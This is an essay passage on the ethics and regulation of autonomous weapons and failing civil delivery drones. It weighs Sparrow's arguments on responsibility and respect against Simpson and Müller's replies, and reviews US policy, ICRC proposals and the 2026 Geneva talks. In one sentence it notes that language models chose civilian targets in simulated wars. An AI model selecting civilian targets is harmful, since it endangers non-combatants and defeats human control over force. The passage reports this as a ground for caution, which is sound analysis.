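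The objection is very weak when applied to a failing civil drone. The planner's designers want the drone to miss everyone, unlike the racist soldier, who wants his victims dead. Parachutes and airbags do not act for moral reasons either, and nobody objects to them on that ground. The reasons that matter are those of the people who set the planner's weights. If a company set a low penalty for hitting people because it wanted to recover its aircraft, it acted for a bad reason, whether a machine or a human pilot carried out the policy.

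### Who answers for the result?

Sparrow's best-known argument, from 2007, concerns blame. Simpson and Müller quote his example of an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects them all:

- The designers built a system that learns and adapts, so they could not predict or control what it did.
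- The commander gave a lawful order, and commanders are not responsible when a subordinate disobeys one.
- Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer. By then its own life would probably have moral value, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would save nothing.

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that will probably kill people unjustly without anyone being responsible.

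Simpson and Müller reply with the example of child soldiers, which Sparrow also uses. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed, trained and led the child are clearly responsible. For a similar reason, it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and leave them alone. The less competent an agent is, the stronger the case against whoever gave it a dangerous job.

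Simpson and Müller then describe how responsibility for a bridge is shared. The engineer must design and build it to a required degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level, and a public official checks that it meets the legal standard. If a bridge rated for five tonnes collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible. But if it was properly built and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame.

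Autonomous weapons could leave the same gap. Suppose the morally required standard allowed one civilian to be attacked for every 100 enemy soldiers, because nobody could build anything more reliable. If the makers and commanders met that standard, Simpson and Müller think nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may have to pay for a rare side effect of a medicine it was right to sell.

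This answers Sparrow's moral question well but leaves a legal problem. A prosecutor in a war crimes trial usually has to show what the accused intended or knew, and carelessness is often not enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore calls for rules that go beyond individual intent.

The bridge comparison fits civil drones almost exactly. Aviation authorities already demand more evidence of reliability for riskier flights. When a sharp metal edge cut the parachute line of a Matternet drone in Zurich, investigators could examine the drone's design without asking whether its software was a moral agent. A law could also make operators pay for any injury their drones cause, whether or not anyone was at fault.

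### Would machines break the rules less often?

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that machines could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. It does not get frightened or angry, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin also points out that the human standard is not very high. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

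Critics reply that being better than soldiers is not enough. An officer who carelessly killed two civilians for every ten enemy fighters could not excuse it by saying that other units killed three. Arkin's argument is also based only on total deaths, which many people consider the wrong way to think about killing.

Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons without relying on the total. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and add a case of their own:

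| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Cut the risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift the risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Cut the risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk causes fewer deaths than cutting it equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer, and those people could reasonably object. Nobody has that objection to the unequal cut, because it makes everyone safer than before.

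Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the unequal cut. The attacker's soldiers would avoid danger altogether, and civilians on the other side would be safer than if human soldiers had attacked. Their two conditions are that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows.

Whether any weapon meets the first condition is an open factual question. Simpson and Müller cite Arkin, who expects that machines will meet it, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who argues that they won't. The language models that chose civilian targets in simulated wars are a reason for caution, although they weren't built for that job. The comparison also assumes that the war will happen either way. If a government starts a war because it no longer has to risk its own soldiers, the risk to civilians should be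 compared with the risk they would have faced in peacetime. Remotely piloted drones raise the same worry, so it is not an objection to autonomy alone.

The same test can be applied to civil drones. If steering software lowers the risk to everyone under a route compared with letting the drone fall unsteered, they all have a reason to want it. But a planner that keeps sending drones to the same garden resembles the policy that shifts risk to a minority. It would fail the test because the gardener would be in more danger than if the drones fell unsteered.

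The choice of comparison matters here too. Steering software has to be better than letting a drone fall unsteered, but the delivery service has to justify flying drones over people's homes in the first place, perhaps by showing that it replaces vans that would have injured more people.

### Does it show disrespect?

In 2016 Sparrow raised a different objection, which would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people at war must still treat each other as persons. A soldier who decides that someone is a lawful target has at least considered whether that person has a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody seems to have decided that this person should die.

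Sparrow acknowledges that if cruise missiles and landmines can be compatible with respect, it is hard to explain why an autonomous weapon could not be. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it.

Sparrow therefore bases his objection on the attitude that using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but people widely regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared custom, and Sparrow takes public hostility to "killer robots" as evidence that most people think using them shows contempt. He admits that this is a weaker foundation than some critics of the weapons have claimed, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

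The weakness is that customs change. If people came to see machines as more careful than frightened young soldiers, sending the soldiers might seem the disrespectful choice. Sparrow can answer that the duty of respect would remain even if people showed respect differently, but then his argument would no longer support a permanent ban.

Nobody attacks anyone when a delivery drone fails, so Nagel's requirement does not apply in the same way. Designers could still show contempt for people through the software, for example by having it rank them by age or protect the aircraft at their expense. The hardest case is again the gardener, because the planner deliberately steers the drone towards that person. The gardener may well feel like a number in someone else's calculation. But a human pilot who followed the same rule would make the same calculation, so the gardener's complaint is about the rule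 rather than the machine. Letting the drone fall at random would not show anyone more respect.

### Who should set the rule?

If most objections to a civil drone's choice are really objections to its rule, it matters a great deal who writes that rule. The philosopher Jason Millar raised this question about self-driving cars, using the case of the child at the tunnel entrance. He compared the car's designers to doctors. A doctor may know more than the patient, but should still get the patient's consent before settling a deeply personal question, such as whether to keep an implanted defibrillator switched on near the end of life. Millar thought engineers would overstep in a similar way if they decided whether a passenger should die for a child. In a small online poll about the case in 2014, 44% of respondents wanted the passenger to decide, 33% chose lawmakers, and 12% chose the manufacturer.

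The people under a drone are not in the patient's position. The drone carries no passenger, and they did not buy it. They cannot each choose a setting, because anyone could ask the drone to land on the neighbours. They have to choose one together or let someone else choose for them.

The manufacturer understands the software best, but it also wants to sell drones and keep them intact. The operator knows the routes, but it also wants to save its aircraft. If each company wrote its own rule, two drones that failed over the same street might follow different priorities, and residents might never learn what they were. A regulator can require one published rule and check it. Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities have a duty to do this when a technology puts people at risk without their consent.

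However, a regulator's engineers have no special authority to decide whether to put five people at 10% risk or one person at 40%. Elected representatives could set the main priorities after hearing from people who live under the routes, and the regulator could turn those priorities into numbers and tests. A national opinion poll would be a poor substitute, because most voters would never live beside the convenient field. The manufacturer would then have to prove that its software followed the rule, and the operator would remain responsible for maintenance and for where the drone flew.

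This arrangement does not work for armed drones, because the civilians most at risk usually live in another country. They cannot vote for the government that sets the rule or complain to its regulator. That is a strong reason for governments to agree on limits.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Commanders can exercise judgment when they choose where, when and against what to use a weapon, as long as it then behaves as they intended. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

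Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts several types, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

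The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it would not govern where a failing surveillance drone came down. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Reviews would then cover more of the process behind a strike like the one at Minab.

The policy may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to more civilian deaths and more attacks on friendly forces.

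Congress may write some of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The bill would make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. It would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do much of the testing.

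The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, wants much stricter limits. Since 2021 it has called on governments to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any others whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would allow the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. Users would also have to limit how long the weapon operated and over how wide an area, and a person would have to be able to intervene in time.

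The test in the American policy is whether a weapon does what its commander intended, so a reliable drone that hunted soldiers could pass. The ICRC would ban that drone however reliable it was, because it would ban all autonomous weapons that target people. This fits the argument from respect. The ICRC would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which addresses the worry about responsibility.

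Governments have not chosen between these approaches. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on autonomous weapons. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, 2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thoni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

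Thoni expects the work to establish which weapons international law already forbids and which it allows with restrictions. The countries left open whether the result will be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding text.
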